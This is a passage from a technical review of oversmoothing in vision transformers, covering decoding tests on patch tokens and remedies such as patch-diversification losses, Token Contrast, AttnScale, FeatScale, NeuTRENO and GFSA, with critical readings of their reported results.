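Even so, the tests don't show that high-norm tokens have lost the information about their patches. Both studies appear to have fitted one decoder to all the tokens and then scored the two groups separately. About 98% of the examples came from normal tokens, so errors on high-norm tokens had little effect on training, and the decoder may not have learned how those tokens encode their patches. Training a separate, non-linear decoder on the high-norm tokens would be a fairer test.

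The pattern also depends on the architecture. In Swin-S, which merges patches in stages, the longest tokens had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the others. In PVT-b2, another staged design, a decoder predicted their positions with 100% accuracy but reconstructed their pixels less well. The long tokens may always appear in the same place, so the perfect position score isn't necessarily a sign of rich local content.

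High-norm tokens can't account for homogenization across a whole image, because if they are 2.37% of the tokens, fewer than 5% of token pairs include one. Losing their local content also seems to reduce segmentation accuracy fairly little. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and segmentation accuracy on the ADE20k dataset rose from 46.6% to 47.9%. It rose by only 0.2 points in DeiT III and 0.1 points in OpenCLIP.

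### How much depends on the training objective

The normal tokens in the table differ widely between models. Those from both DINOv2 models gave much better position predictions than those from OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, although there were about 1,370 possible positions instead of 196. They also gave lower reconstruction errors.

Across the four models, reconstruction error is higher where one normal token classifies the image more accurately. DeiT3-M, a supervised model, has both the highest single-token accuracy and the highest reconstruction error. This pattern would fit a trade-off in which classification training makes patch tokens hold more information about the whole image and less local detail. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are just four models and they also differ in size, data and resolution.

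Baxevanakis and colleagues credit DINOv2's good results to iBOT, which they say encourages tokens to keep local information. The controlled comparison by Weng and colleagues doesn't support this as a general claim. Adding iBOT hardly changed how well a linear decoder could recover appearance in small models, and it made recovery worse in the last block of large ones. DINOv2's advantage may come from another part of its training, or from combining iBOT with much more data.

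The prediction target of the patch loss also matters. MAE and SimMIM are trained to reconstruct pixels, so discarding colour would directly raise their loss. In iBOT, two patches with different textures can have nearly the same target if they belong to the same kind of object.

The poor reconstruction from DeiT3-M may partly reflect the linear decoder. If the reported error is a sum of squares over pixels with the usual ImageNet scaling, it corresponds to about 13 dB. The non-linear decoder of Rathjens and colleagues reached 24.0 dB on the Base version of DeiT III. The models differ in size, and the non-linear decoder could also use neighbouring tokens, so the gap doesn't prove that the tokens hold detail in non-linear form. But the gap is large enough that a poor linear score for a supervised model shouldn't be taken to mean that the detail has been erased.

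Architecture can matter more than the training objective. Rathjens and colleagues found that DETR's reconstructions still drifted toward typical colours and shapes after they retrained it to classify images instead of detecting objects. When they removed later parts of the convolutional network in front of the transformer, the reconstructions kept more of the original colour and shape. In models with a convolutional front end, much of the abstraction may happen before any patch token reaches an attention layer.

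### Decodability and similarity on the same tokens

None of these studies compares cosine similarity or the deviation-to-mean ratio with the decodability of image content at every layer of the same model. The closest measure is the effective rank that Weng and colleagues measured, which predicts decodability poorly. It fell at all four model sizes, but appearance became harder to decode at only two. It also fell more in ViT-B than in ViT-L (8.1 against 7.6 points), yet only ViT-L lost decodable appearance across all six groups. Effective rank doesn't predict matching either, which worsened in the small models and improved in the large ones.

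The effective rank was calculated without subtracting the mean token, so a larger mean component alone could have lowered it. Subtracting the mean first might give a rank that relates more closely to decodability.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, but for position instead of image content. They measured how strongly the cosine similarity between two tokens depends on their distance on the grid. They shuffled the patch contents and left the position signals in place, so that the resemblance between neighbouring patches would not affect the result. They also trained a linear decoder to predict each token's exact position.

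One study examined four ViT-B models with learned position embeddings using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each token as a combination of a few learned features. About 20 of the autoencoder's 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns. Removing these features at block 2 of a supervised model lowered position accuracy from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features left it at 99.1%.

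The autoencoder doesn't reproduce tokens perfectly. When Mannes and colleagues added back the part it had missed, a linear decoder's accuracy at identifying token positions returned to between 57% and 93%. Yet the correlation between cosine similarity and closeness on the grid stayed between 0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that closer tokens are always more alike. Cosine similarity can therefore miss information that a linear decoder can use, although this test involved artificially edited tokens in an early block.

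Position is an unreliable stand-in for local content in some newer models because they use rotary position embeddings. These rotate the queries and keys in every block according to each patch's row and column, so every block receives position afresh. In other experiments, Mannes and colleagues switched the rotations off in the first six blocks of four such models and back on from the seventh. By the last block, the similarity pattern had recovered 50% to 71% of its normal strength. Colour and texture enter the patch tokens only once, at the patch embedding, so a good position score in the last layer of a rotary model isn't evidence that colour and texture have survived.

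The larger models of Weng and colleagues would be the best place to look for a link between token similarity and image content, which has not yet been established, because both effective rank and decodability fell in those models. If whitening the tokens restored the decodability scores, compression would explain both changes.

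## Training losses that keep patch tokens distinct

A classification loss doesn't require the patch tokens of an image to differ, so one remedy is to add a loss that does. It can push tokens apart, tie each token to its own patch, or supervise patches with their own labels. All of these methods need training or at least fine-tuning, but they add no computation when the finished model runs.

### Patch diversification

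*Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* adds three terms to the usual classification loss, each with a weight of 1. Here, $h_i^{[1]}$ and $h_i^{[L]}$ denote the token of patch $i$ in the first and last layers.

**The cosine loss** is the mean absolute cosine similarity between the last-layer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{|h_i^{[L]\top} h_j^{[L]}|}{\|h_i^{[L]}\|\,\|h_j^{[L]}\|}.$$

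The loss reaches zero when all the tokens are perpendicular to one another, which is possible for 196 tokens with 768 entries each. It doesn't depend on what the patches show, so it penalizes similarity between two patches of sky just as it does between a patch of sky and a patch of roof. It can also fall without any gain in local content. In the earlier three-token example, subtracting the mean lowers it from 0.980 to 0.471.

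**The contrastive loss** ties each last-layer token to the first-layer token of the same patch. Let $s_i$ be the inner product of patch $i$'s two tokens, and let $t_i$ be the inner product of its first-layer token with the average last-layer token of all the other patches. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{t_i}}.$$

Training treats the first-layer tokens as fixed targets, so the network can't lower the loss by making the targets easier to match.

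Dividing the fraction by its numerator gives a more revealing form. With $d_i$ for the deviation of patch $i$'s last-layer token from the image's average,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\tfrac{n}{n-1}\, h_i^{[1]\top} d_i\right)\right).$$

The loss does not depend on the mean component of the last layer. If all the tokens are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and it falls as each token's deviation from the mean aligns with the early token for the same patch. Two sky patches can still end up with identical tokens, because the loss compares each patch with the average of the others rather than with each one separately. Early tokens also contain position, so keeping position alone may lower the loss somewhat.

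**The mixing loss** builds on CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. Each patch has to predict the class of the image it came from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\left(g(h_i^{[L]}),\, y_i\right).$$

Here $g$ is a linear classifier that all patches share, $y_i$ is the label of patch $i$'s source image, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. If each image supplies half the patches and all the tokens are identical, the loss cannot fall below 0.69.

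But the mixing loss doesn't require patch tokens from the same image to differ. A patch of grass behind a dog gets the label "dog", so the loss is lower when that patch's token carries information about the whole image. The loss does train the final patch tokens directly, though.

### What the three losses achieved in 2021

| Model | ImageNet accuracy without the losses (%) | With them (%) | Training |
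|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, 12 blocks | 80.4 | 81.2 | from scratch |
| DeiT-Small, 24 blocks | 80.3 | 82.2 | from scratch |
| DeiT-Base, 12 blocks | 82.1 | 82.9 | from scratch |
| DeiT-Base, 24 blocks | 82.1 | 83.3 | from scratch |
| Swin-Base | 83.4 | 83.7 | 30 epochs of fine-tuning |
| ViT-Large, pre-trained on ImageNet-22k | 83.6 | 83.9 | 30 epochs of fine-tuning |

Three runs of the 12-block DeiT-Base with the losses scored between 82.82% and 82.89%, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains. The losses also reduced the cosine similarity in the last layer to about the level of ResNet-50, though this is partly what the cosine loss trains for.

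The deeper models gained most, as expected if the losses correct a problem that grows with depth. However, Touvron and colleagues reached 82.4% with a 24-block model of DeiT-Small's width using LayerScale and no patch loss. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't show that token similarity limited the deeper model's accuracy.

The segmentation tests used only Swin models. Results are given in mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual score, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes. On the ADE20K dataset, the losses raised Swin-Base from 48.1% to 48.4% and Swin-Large from 52.0% to 53.1%. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, they raised Swin-Base from 80.4% to 80.8% and Swin-Large from 82.3% to 82.7%. Swin-Large reached 54.5% on ADE20K and 83.6% on Cityscapes when predictions were averaged over several image sizes,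 the best published results at the time.

The losses raised Swin-Large's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points but its ADE20K score by 1.1 points, so classification accuracy may understate the benefit for dense tasks. Unfortunately, the researchers didn't run the same test on the 24-block DeiT, where similarity was high and accuracy improved far more.

An ablation on the 24-block DeiT-Base tried every combination of the losses:

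| Losses added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1 |
| Cosine | 82.5 |
| Contrastive | 82.6 |
| Mixing | 82.8 |
| Cosine and contrastive | 83.1 |
| Cosine and mixing | 83.1 |
| Contrastive and mixing | 83.3 |
| All three | 83.3 |

The cosine loss penalizes similarity most directly, but it helped least on its own and added nothing when combined with the other two losses. This doesn't fit well with the view that similarity itself was the problem. Supervising what each token should contain seems to have been more useful than penalizing tokens for being similar.

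### The change in augmentation

The models trained with the new losses also used different augmentation from the baselines. MixUp blends two whole images pixel by pixel, so no patch belongs to just one of them and the mixing loss can't be used with it. The researchers therefore removed MixUp. They also removed repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image in the same batch, while the baselines kept both.

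The accuracy of the baseline 12-block DeiT-Base fell from 81.8% to 80.3% without MixUp and to 78.4% without repeated augmentation, while the models with the patch losses stayed at 82.7%. By these numbers, the main comparison understates the benefit of the losses.

The 78.4% figure may be unusually low, though. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Principle of Diversity*, trained the same model for the same 300 epochs without repeated augmentation and reached 80.98%. In a cleaner experiment, both runs would use the same mixed images and differ only in whether they use the patch losses.

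### Penalizing redundancy in tokens, attention and weights

Chen and colleagues added penalties at three levels of the network:

- *Tokens.* The cosine loss separates the patches within a layer. Another term acts between layers, where they consider both a penalty on similarity between a patch's tokens and the contrastive loss, which rewards that similarity.
- *Attention.* The penalty $\|A^\top A - I\|_F^2$ pushes the attention maps of a layer's heads, collected in $A$, towards being perpendicular to one another.
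- *Weights.* One option rescales the weight vectors to length one and maximizes the smallest distance between any two of them.

Chen and colleagues also kept the mixing loss. Accuracy rose from 79.78% to 80.61% for DeiT-Small, from 80.98% to 81.68% for DeiT-Base, and from 80.03% to 81.79% for the 24-block DeiT-Small. Fine-tuned Swin models gained 0.15 to 0.32 points. The original ViT-Small and ViT-Base gained about 2 points each. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the two models lacking the diversity that DeiT already gets from its augmentation and Swin from its design. Some of that gain may come simply from training on mixed images.

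Adding the terms one after another to DeiT-Small shows how much each contributed to the 0.83 points. Each time listed is for one epoch of training with only that kind of penalty added.

| Term | Accuracy gain (points) | Time per epoch (baseline 582 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing loss | 0.21 | not reported |
| Token penalties | 0.44 | 590 s |
| Attention penalty | 0.10 | 595 s |
| Weight penalty | 0.08 | 677 s |

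The weight penalty makes training 16% slower for a gain that could be noise. It also needs careful tuning, since its best coefficient varied 500-fold between models. Chen and colleagues tuned the coefficients for each model but used standard settings for the baselines, which gives their versions a small advantage.

They also tried six penalties on the tokens, one at a time, and each raised DeiT-Small's accuracy, to between 79.92% and 80.20%. Since penalties with such different aims all helped a little, part of the benefit may come from regularization in general.

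Their survey of pretrained models is further evidence against using token similarity to predict accuracy. Most of the newer designs they measured had more similar patch tokens than the original vision transformer, although these designs generally classify images better. The main exception was a model trained with SAM, a method that looks for weights whose loss changes little when they shift slightly. That model's tokens were less alike, even though no training loss targeted diversity.

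### Token Contrast

Uniform tokens directly harm weakly supervised segmentation, where a model has to outline objects but its training images have only labels such as "dog" or "car". The usual first step is to compute a class activation map. Each patch's score for class $c$ is the dot product of its token $f_p$ and the classifier's weight vector $w_c$. Negative scores are set to zero, and the rest are divided by the largest score in the image. If all the tokens are equal and the score is positive, every patch gets a value of 1, so the map marks the whole image as class $c$.

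Tokens that are merely similar can cause the same failure. Suppose the mean token contributes 10 to every score and the deviations add between −1 and 1. After scaling, the map runs from 0.82 to 1, so every patch exceeds a threshold of 0.7 even if the dog patches always score higher than the wall patches. The tokens still carry local content in this case, so subtracting the mean score before scaling might be enough and is worth trying before any retraining.

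Ru, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Token Contrast for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, use an earlier layer to teach the last one:

1. Attach an extra classifier to block 10 of a 12-block ViT-B and compute its activation map.
2. Label patches above 0.7 as that object and patches below 0.25 as background, and ignore the rest.
3. Pull together the final tokens of patches with the same label, and push apart those with different labels.

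Let $c_{ij}$ be the absolute cosine similarity between the final tokens of patches $i$ and $j$, let $Y_i$ be patch $i$'s label from block 10, and let $N^+$ and $N^-$ count the pairs with equal and different labels. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ptc}} = \frac{1}{N^+} \sum_{Y_i = Y_j} (1 - c_{ij}) + \frac{1}{N^-} \sum_{Y_i \ne Y_j} c_{ij}.$$

On the validation images of PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, this loss raised the mIoU of the final activation map from 27.9% to 62.5%. The map from block 10 already scored 53.8% without the loss, so using that earlier block would have recovered most of the improvement. The final map reached 70.5% after Ru and colleagues added a loss on class tokens from different crops and two losses on the segmentation output.

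The finished system scored 69.8% on VOC, compared with 80.5% for the same backbone trained on full pixel labels. It also worked with ViT-S and ViT-L, whose activation maps were equally poor without it.

The method depends heavily on its teacher. The final map scored 70.5% with the extra classifier at block 10, but 63.5% at block 8 and 43.1% at block 11. Poorly chosen thresholds lowered the segmentation score from 68.1% to as little as 51.2%.

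The absolute value also matters. With ordinary cosine similarity, the final map scored only 36.5%. Ru and colleagues suggest this is because tokens pointing in opposite directions are still correlated. That can't be the whole explanation, because a linear classifier easily separates opposite tokens.

### Choosing a loss

| Loss | Signal it adds | What could satisfy it without local detail | Where it fits |
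|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | All tokens should point in different directions | A fixed, different vector at each position | A short fine-tuning test of whether lower similarity helps |
| Contrastive | Each token should match its own early token | Position information | Tasks that need the patch's own appearance |
| Mixing | Each patch should predict its source image's class | One summary per source image | Classifiers trained from scratch with CutMix |
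| Token Contrast | Patches of one object should be alike and differ from the rest | One vector per object | Segmentation from image-level labels |

The contrastive loss is the most promising choice if decoding tests suggest that colour or texture has been erased. It needs the same grid of patches in the first and last layers, so it doesn't work with Swin, which merges patches. Whether it preserves appearance is untested, because the experiments measured accuracy and similarity but didn't decode local content. Token Contrast would be a poor choice here because it rewards the model for removing differences within an object.

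Losses that specify which patches should be alike have influenced later work more than a blanket penalty on similarity has. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Prompt Clustering for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, pull confident patches of a class together and push them away from uncertain ones. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *MoRe*, apply a similar loss between class tokens and patch tokens to stop class tokens from attending to irrelevant patches, a problem they treat as separate from oversmoothing. Gram anchoring, from *DINOv3* (2025), regularizes patch features during long self-supervised training.

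Token Contrast no longer leads its field. *DuPL* (2024) reports 72.2% on VOC with the same type of backbone, against 69.8% for Token Contrast. *DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights of CLIP's image encoder unchanged and corrects its over-smoothed attention without training, using attention maps from Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

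## Changes to attention that preserve differences between patches

Unlike an extra training loss, these remedies change the attention layer so that it removes less of the deviation component, restores some of it, or keeps the attention weights from becoming uniform. Most add few or no parameters and have reported gains of around one point on ImageNet, although several of those gains depend heavily on the baseline.

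### Rescaling the deviation component

Wang and colleagues, who proved the low-pass theorem, propose two methods. The first, AttnScale, splits each attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder, and then enlarges the remainder:

$$A_{LP} = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad A_{HP} = A - A_{LP}, \qquad \hat{A} = A_{LP} + (\omega + 1)A_{HP}.$$

Each head in each layer learns its own $\omega$, which starts at zero, where $\hat{A}$ equals $A$. For the two-token matrix with $\omega = 1$,

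$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer now keeps 80% of the difference between the tokens instead of 40%, and their mean doesn't change. At $\omega = 1.5$ the matrix becomes the identity, so the tokens no longer mix. Above 1.5, some weights turn negative and the layer enlarges the difference. Ordinary attention can't enlarge the difference between two tokens.

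AttnScale can only amplify differences that attention preserves between tokens. If every row of $A$ is the same, all tokens receive the same output for any $\omega$. When those rows concentrate on an attention sink, a larger $\omega$ moves the shared output further from the average token, which may enlarge the mean component.

The second method, FeatScale, works on the attention update $U$ after the heads have been combined:

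$$U' = \mathrm{DC}[U]\,(I + \mathrm{diag}(s)) + \mathrm{HC}[U]\,(I + \mathrm{diag}(t)).$$

The vectors $s$ and $t$ hold one learned number per channel and also start at zero. LayerScale, by contrast, multiplies both components of a channel by the same factor. In the earlier made-up block, attention adds 4 to a mean component of 10 and 0.2 to a deviation component of 4, which lowers the ratio of deviation to mean from 0.40 to 0.30. If every entry of $s$ is −0.5 and every entry of $t$ is 1, the update adds 2 and 0.4 instead, and the ratio falls only to 0.37.

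AttnScale adds 72 parameters to a 12-layer DeiT-Small, which has 22 million, and FeatScale adds 9,216. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the loss of inference speed.

| Model | Baseline (%) | AttnScale (%) | FeatScale (%) | Speed lost (AttnScale / FeatScale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, 12 layers | 79.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 11% / 5% |
| DeiT-Small, 24 layers | 80.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 14% / 8% |
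| CaiT-Small, 24 layers | 82.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 9% / 4% |
| Swin-Small | 83.0 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 7% / 7% |

The 24-layer DeiT gains less from the methods than the 12-layer one, though it should gain more if they corrected a problem that worsens with depth. The 24-layer gains are also measured against a reproduced baseline that scored 80.5%. Against the 81.0% that Touvron and colleagues published, the gains are only 0.1 and 0.3 points. LayerScale alone reached 82.4% at this depth.

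The learned weights are better evidence for the filtering account than the accuracies are. Training could have moved the weights in either direction, but it mostly amplified the deviation component, more strongly in deeper layers. FeatScale also lowered the mean absolute cosine similarity between tokens in the deep layers of the 24-layer DeiT, although Wang and colleagues show this only in a plot.

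Both methods start out as ordinary attention, so adding them to a trained model doesn't initially change its output. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two CaiT models this way for 60 epochs and trained the unmodified models for another 60 epochs. The modified models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher.

A later test did not reproduce the largest gain in the table. *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2023) reports 79.96% for the 12-layer DeiT-Small trained with FeatScale and 79.97% without it. On the smaller DeiT-Tiny, FeatScale gave a gain of about 0.2 points, averaged over five runs.

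Two related methods subtract shared content directly. Centred attention, from Ali, Galanti and Wolf (2023), subtracts $1/n$ from every attention weight, which leaves only $A_{HP}$. With a residual connection and a value weight of 1, it multiplies the difference between the two example tokens by 1.4 and leaves their mean unchanged. ContraNorm, from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), is a normalization step that subtracts from each token a weighted average of all the tokens, with the largest weights on the most similar ones.

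### Feeding early values back in

NeuTRENO, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, adds first-layer content to every later attention layer. They derive it by treating attention as a step that reduces a measure of roughness. Let $v_i$ be the value vector of token $i$, let $u_i$ be its output, and let $c_{ij}$ say how strongly tokens $i$ and $j$ should agree. The roughness is

$$J(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\|u_i - u_j\|^2.$$

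Its gradient with respect to $u_i$ is $\sum_j C_{ij}(u_i - u_j)$, where $C_{ij} = c_{ij} + c_{ji}$. Now start from $u_i = v_i$ and take one step downhill, with a step size of $1/\sum_j C_{ij}$. The $v_i$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_j C_{ij}\,v_j}{\sum_j C_{ij}}.$$

If $C_{ij}$ is the exponential of the scaled product of two keys, this is softmax attention with queries equal to keys. Real attention uses separate queries, so the match isn't exact, but in a trained DeiT the steps computed with queries and with keys alone had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97.

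Image-denoising methods that minimize such a functional usually add a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|u_i - f_i\|^2$, for straying too far from the original signal $f$. Nguyen and colleagues use the first layer's value vectors, $v_i^{(1)}$, as that signal. The same downhill step then gives

$$u_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j + \tilde{\lambda}\,(v_i^{(1)} - v_i).$$

The correction is zero in the first layer and grows as a token's values move away from their first-layer values. Suppose the two-token matrix acts repeatedly, with no residual connection and with value vectors equal to the tokens. Plain attention multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.4 each time. With $\tilde{\lambda} = 0.6$, the setting for the vision models, each new difference is −0.2 times the previous one plus 0.6 times the original, so the difference converges to half its original size.

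Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed attention matrix, the tokens can't all converge to one vector if their first-layer values differ. The model can still be unstable. At $\tilde{\lambda} = 2$, each new difference in the example is −1.6 times the previous one plus 2 times the original. The difference swings between positive and negative values and is more than ten times its original size after eight layers. On ADE20K segmentation, setting $\tilde{\lambda}$ between 0.2 and 1 beat the baseline, while setting it to 2 cut the score from 35.7% to 26.3%.

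In a real network, each layer has its own value matrix, so $v_i^{(1)}$ and $v_i$ needn't describe the same features in the same channels. The subtraction is meaningful only if training aligns them. This is one reason to expect NeuTRENO to work better when the model is trained with it from the start.

| Test | Baseline | With NeuTRENO |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet accuracy | 72.17% | 73.01% |
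| DeiT-Tiny, fine-tuned after ordinary training | 72.17% | 72.63% |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet accuracy | 79.97% | 80.68% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | 35.72% | 37.24% |
| Language model, WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | 34.29 | 33.70 |

The DeiT-Tiny and language results are averages over five runs, and the classification gain is about ten times the variation between runs. Fine-tuning added a third to the original number of epochs, and the baseline apparently had no extra training, so part of the fine-tuned model's gain may come from training longer.

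NeuTRENO adds no parameters and increased inference time by about 0.01%. Raw cosine similarity in the last two layers of the baseline DeiT-Tiny was about 0.9, and NeuTRENO clearly lowered it. But it also lowered similarity in a randomly initialized DeiT-Tiny and in a pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. The formula therefore makes tokens less alike whether or not the network can use the differences. The segmentation score is better evidence that the method helps, because segmentation needs an output at every location.

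### Widening the filter

Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, treat the attention matrix as a graph with tokens as nodes. Ordinary attention then corresponds to the simplest graph filter, $A$ itself. Their method, GFSA, adds the identity and a higher power:

$$H = w_0 I + w_1 A + w_K A^K.$$

The identity passes each token's own value through, while $A^K$ averages over chains of $K$ steps. Positive weights that sum to one still smooth the tokens, but negative weights can sharpen them. With $K = 2$, $w_0 = 0.5$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_K = -0.5$, the two-token matrix becomes

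$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.91 & 0.09 \\ 0.09 & 0.91 \end{pmatrix},$$

which keeps 82% of the difference.

High powers of $A$ take a lot of computation, so GFSA replaces $A^K$ with $A + (K-1)(A^2 - A)$. This is exact for $K = 2$ but can be far off for larger values. At $K = 5$, the true power multiplies the difference between the two tokens by 0.01, while the replacement multiplies it by −0.56. Choi and colleagues prove that the error is at most $2\sqrt{n}K$, but the Frobenius norm of $A^K$ never exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, so this bound doesn't show that the approximation is close.

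GFSA is effectively a learned combination of $I$, $A$ and $A^2$. A 12-layer DeiT-Small reached 79.27% with $K = 2$, below its baseline of 79.8%, and 81.12% with $K = 3$. If all three weights are free, every $K \ge 2$ gives the same set of possible filters, so this gap would have to come from differences in training. But the reported parameter count, at most about one per head, suggests that some weights are fixed or shared, in which case $K$ would also affect what the layer can compute.

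| Model | Baseline (%) | GFSA (%) | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, 12 layers | 79.8 | 81.1 | 28% |
| DeiT-Small, 24 layers | 80.5 | 81.5 | 26% |
| CaiT-Small, 24 layers | 82.6 | 82.8 | 29% |
| Swin-Small | 82.9 | 83.0 | 22% |

The gains on CaiT and Swin are small for a method that reduces speed by about a quarter. Choi and colleagues found that using GFSA only in even-numbered layers kept most of the benefit with less slowdown. Multiplying the values by $A$ twice instead of squaring the matrix also saves computation, since $A^2V = A(AV)$. In the 12-layer DeiT-Small, this lowers the extra work from about 12% of the model's multiplications to 4%.

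Cosine similarity rose less with depth in DeiT-Small when GFSA was added. Choi and colleagues also compared GFSA with ContraNorm under ContraNorm's own training recipe. The 12-layer DeiT-Small scored 77.3% unmodified, 77.8% with ContraNorm and 79.9% with GFSA. At 24 layers, the scores were 77.7%, 78.7% and 79.2%. These baselines are 2 to 3 points below the usual ones, so some of the gain may reflect a poor recipe. Choi and colleagues picked the best $K$ separately for each model, and at 16 layers the choice of $K$ changed accuracy by 1.4 points.

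### Mixing attention across heads or carrying it across layers

Re-attention, from Zhou and colleagues' work on DeepViT, builds each head's attention matrix out of all the heads in the same layer:

$$A'_h = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{H} \theta_{gh}\,A_g\Big).$$

The mixing weights $\theta_{gh}$ are learned, and Norm is a normalization layer. With 12 heads, this adds 144 mixing weights per layer. With this change, the 32-block model gained 1.6 points and its attention maps varied more across blocks, but that variation isn't evidence that the patch tokens became less alike.

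A mixture of heads with positive weights that sum to one is still an average, so mixing preserves differences only if some heads have negative weights or the normalization changes the balance. For example, if one head has the 0.7/0.3 matrix and another is uniform, twice the first minus the second gives the 0.9/0.1 matrix, the same result as AttnScale with $\omega = 1$. If all the heads have collapsed to the same map, mixing them does not help.

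Masumura and Taki carry attention scores from layer to layer instead. Their method comes from modern Hopfield networks, which are models of associative memory with a visible and a hidden state. Attention corresponds to such a network when the hidden state adjusts instantly. If the hidden state adjusts gradually, it keeps a running average of the scores:

$$S_\ell = \alpha' S_{\ell-1} + (1-\alpha')\,\frac{Q_\ell K_\ell^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad X_{\ell+1} = \alpha X_\ell + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}(S_\ell)\,V_\ell.$$

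Here $Q_\ell$, $K_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ are the queries, keys and values of layer $\ell$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The method adds no parameters and little computation. Scores from earlier layers can keep the attention pattern distinct after the current tokens have become too similar to produce a distinct pattern on their own.

This averaging slows the smoothing but doesn't remove it, because the softmax still produces positive weights that sum to one. In the earlier two-token example, the difference between the tokens fell to about $10^{-16}$ after four layers when attention recomputed its weights. If the first layer uses its own scores and later layers average with $\alpha' = 0.5$, again without residual connections, the difference is 0.40, 0.096, 0.012 and 0.0007 after layers one to four. Masumura and Taki prove a weaker upper bound on the decay, which permits slower collapse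 but doesn't guarantee it.

The evidence from trained models is mixed:

- On ImageNet, a ViT-B improved from 76.07% to 77.06% with $\alpha = \alpha' = 0.7$. The baseline is well below the 81.8% that the standard DeiT recipe gives for a model of this size.
- On CIFAR-100, ViT-L gained 2.9 points with $\alpha = \alpha' = 0.5$, while ViT-Tiny lost about one.
- The large group of tokens with a cosine similarity of 1.0 disappeared from the CIFAR-100 ViT-B, though the average stayed high in some layers.
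- In transfer tests with a linear classifier, accuracy on a dataset of car models rose from 51.5% to 87.5%, but accuracy on dog breeds fell from 95.0% to 83.6%. Swings this large in both directions call for a repeat.

An ablation on CIFAR-100 with ViT-Tiny makes it hard to attribute any gain in accuracy to the carried scores. With $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy was 71.2% without them ($\alpha' = 0$), 72.3% at $\alpha' = 0.2$, 70.8% at $\alpha' = 0.3$ and 72.1% at $\alpha' = 0.5$. These fluctuations suggest that variation between runs is about as large as the effect. The unmodified model scored 73.1%.

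### Constraining the value weights

Dovonon and colleagues leave the attention matrix alone and restrict the combined value and output matrix $H$. They write it as

$$H = P\,\Lambda\,P^{-1},$$

learn $P$ and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, and clip the entries of $\Lambda$ to lie between −1 and 0. Those entries are the eigenvalues of $H$, so each attention update subtracts some of the average from the tokens, as in the example with a value weight of −0.5. Training has to handle the inverse of $P$, but afterwards the three factors multiply out into one ordinary matrix.

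This parameterization is the most direct use of the theory, but it worked as predicted only in the small CIFAR-100 model, not in the ImageNet ViT-S. Choi and colleagues say it ensures that oversmoothing doesn't occur, but the ImageNet result doesn't support that claim. A sensible version would at least account for the signs of LayerNorm's scale.

### Tests beyond ImageNet classification

Wang and colleagues tested AttnScale and FeatScale only on ImageNet classification. The evidence for NeuTRENO is the broadest, and includes segmentation and language tasks. NeuTRENO also made DeiT-Tiny somewhat more robust. For example, it raised accuracy from 6.9% to 8.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

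GFSA has the widest range of uses, including language, speech, molecular graphs and code. In speech recognition with 100 hours of training data, it cut the word error rate on clean recordings from 11.0% to 10.3%. In language modelling, it lowered GPT-2's average perplexity only from 18.81 to 18.76. The Hopfield method lowered perplexity more, from 22.9 to 20.7, for a small GPT-2 trained from scratch. These results show that the changes can help other transformers, but they provide little evidence about patch tokens.

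The vision experiments with AttnScale, FeatScale, NeuTRENO, GFSA and the Hopfield method all use supervised training. They measure accuracy and similarity but don't decode colour or texture from the tokens, so nobody has yet shown that any of these methods preserves local appearance.

### Choosing by cause

The choice depends on what the block-by-block measurements and decoding tests found, and on how much training is possible.

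| Diagnosis | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning only | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attention maps remove differences between patches | AttnScale, or GFSA if speed matters less | AttnScale, starting at $\omega = 0$ | Use tokens from an earlier block |
| Attention adds a large vector shared by all patches | FeatScale or centred attention | FeatScale, starting at $s = t = 0$ | Subtract the mean token |
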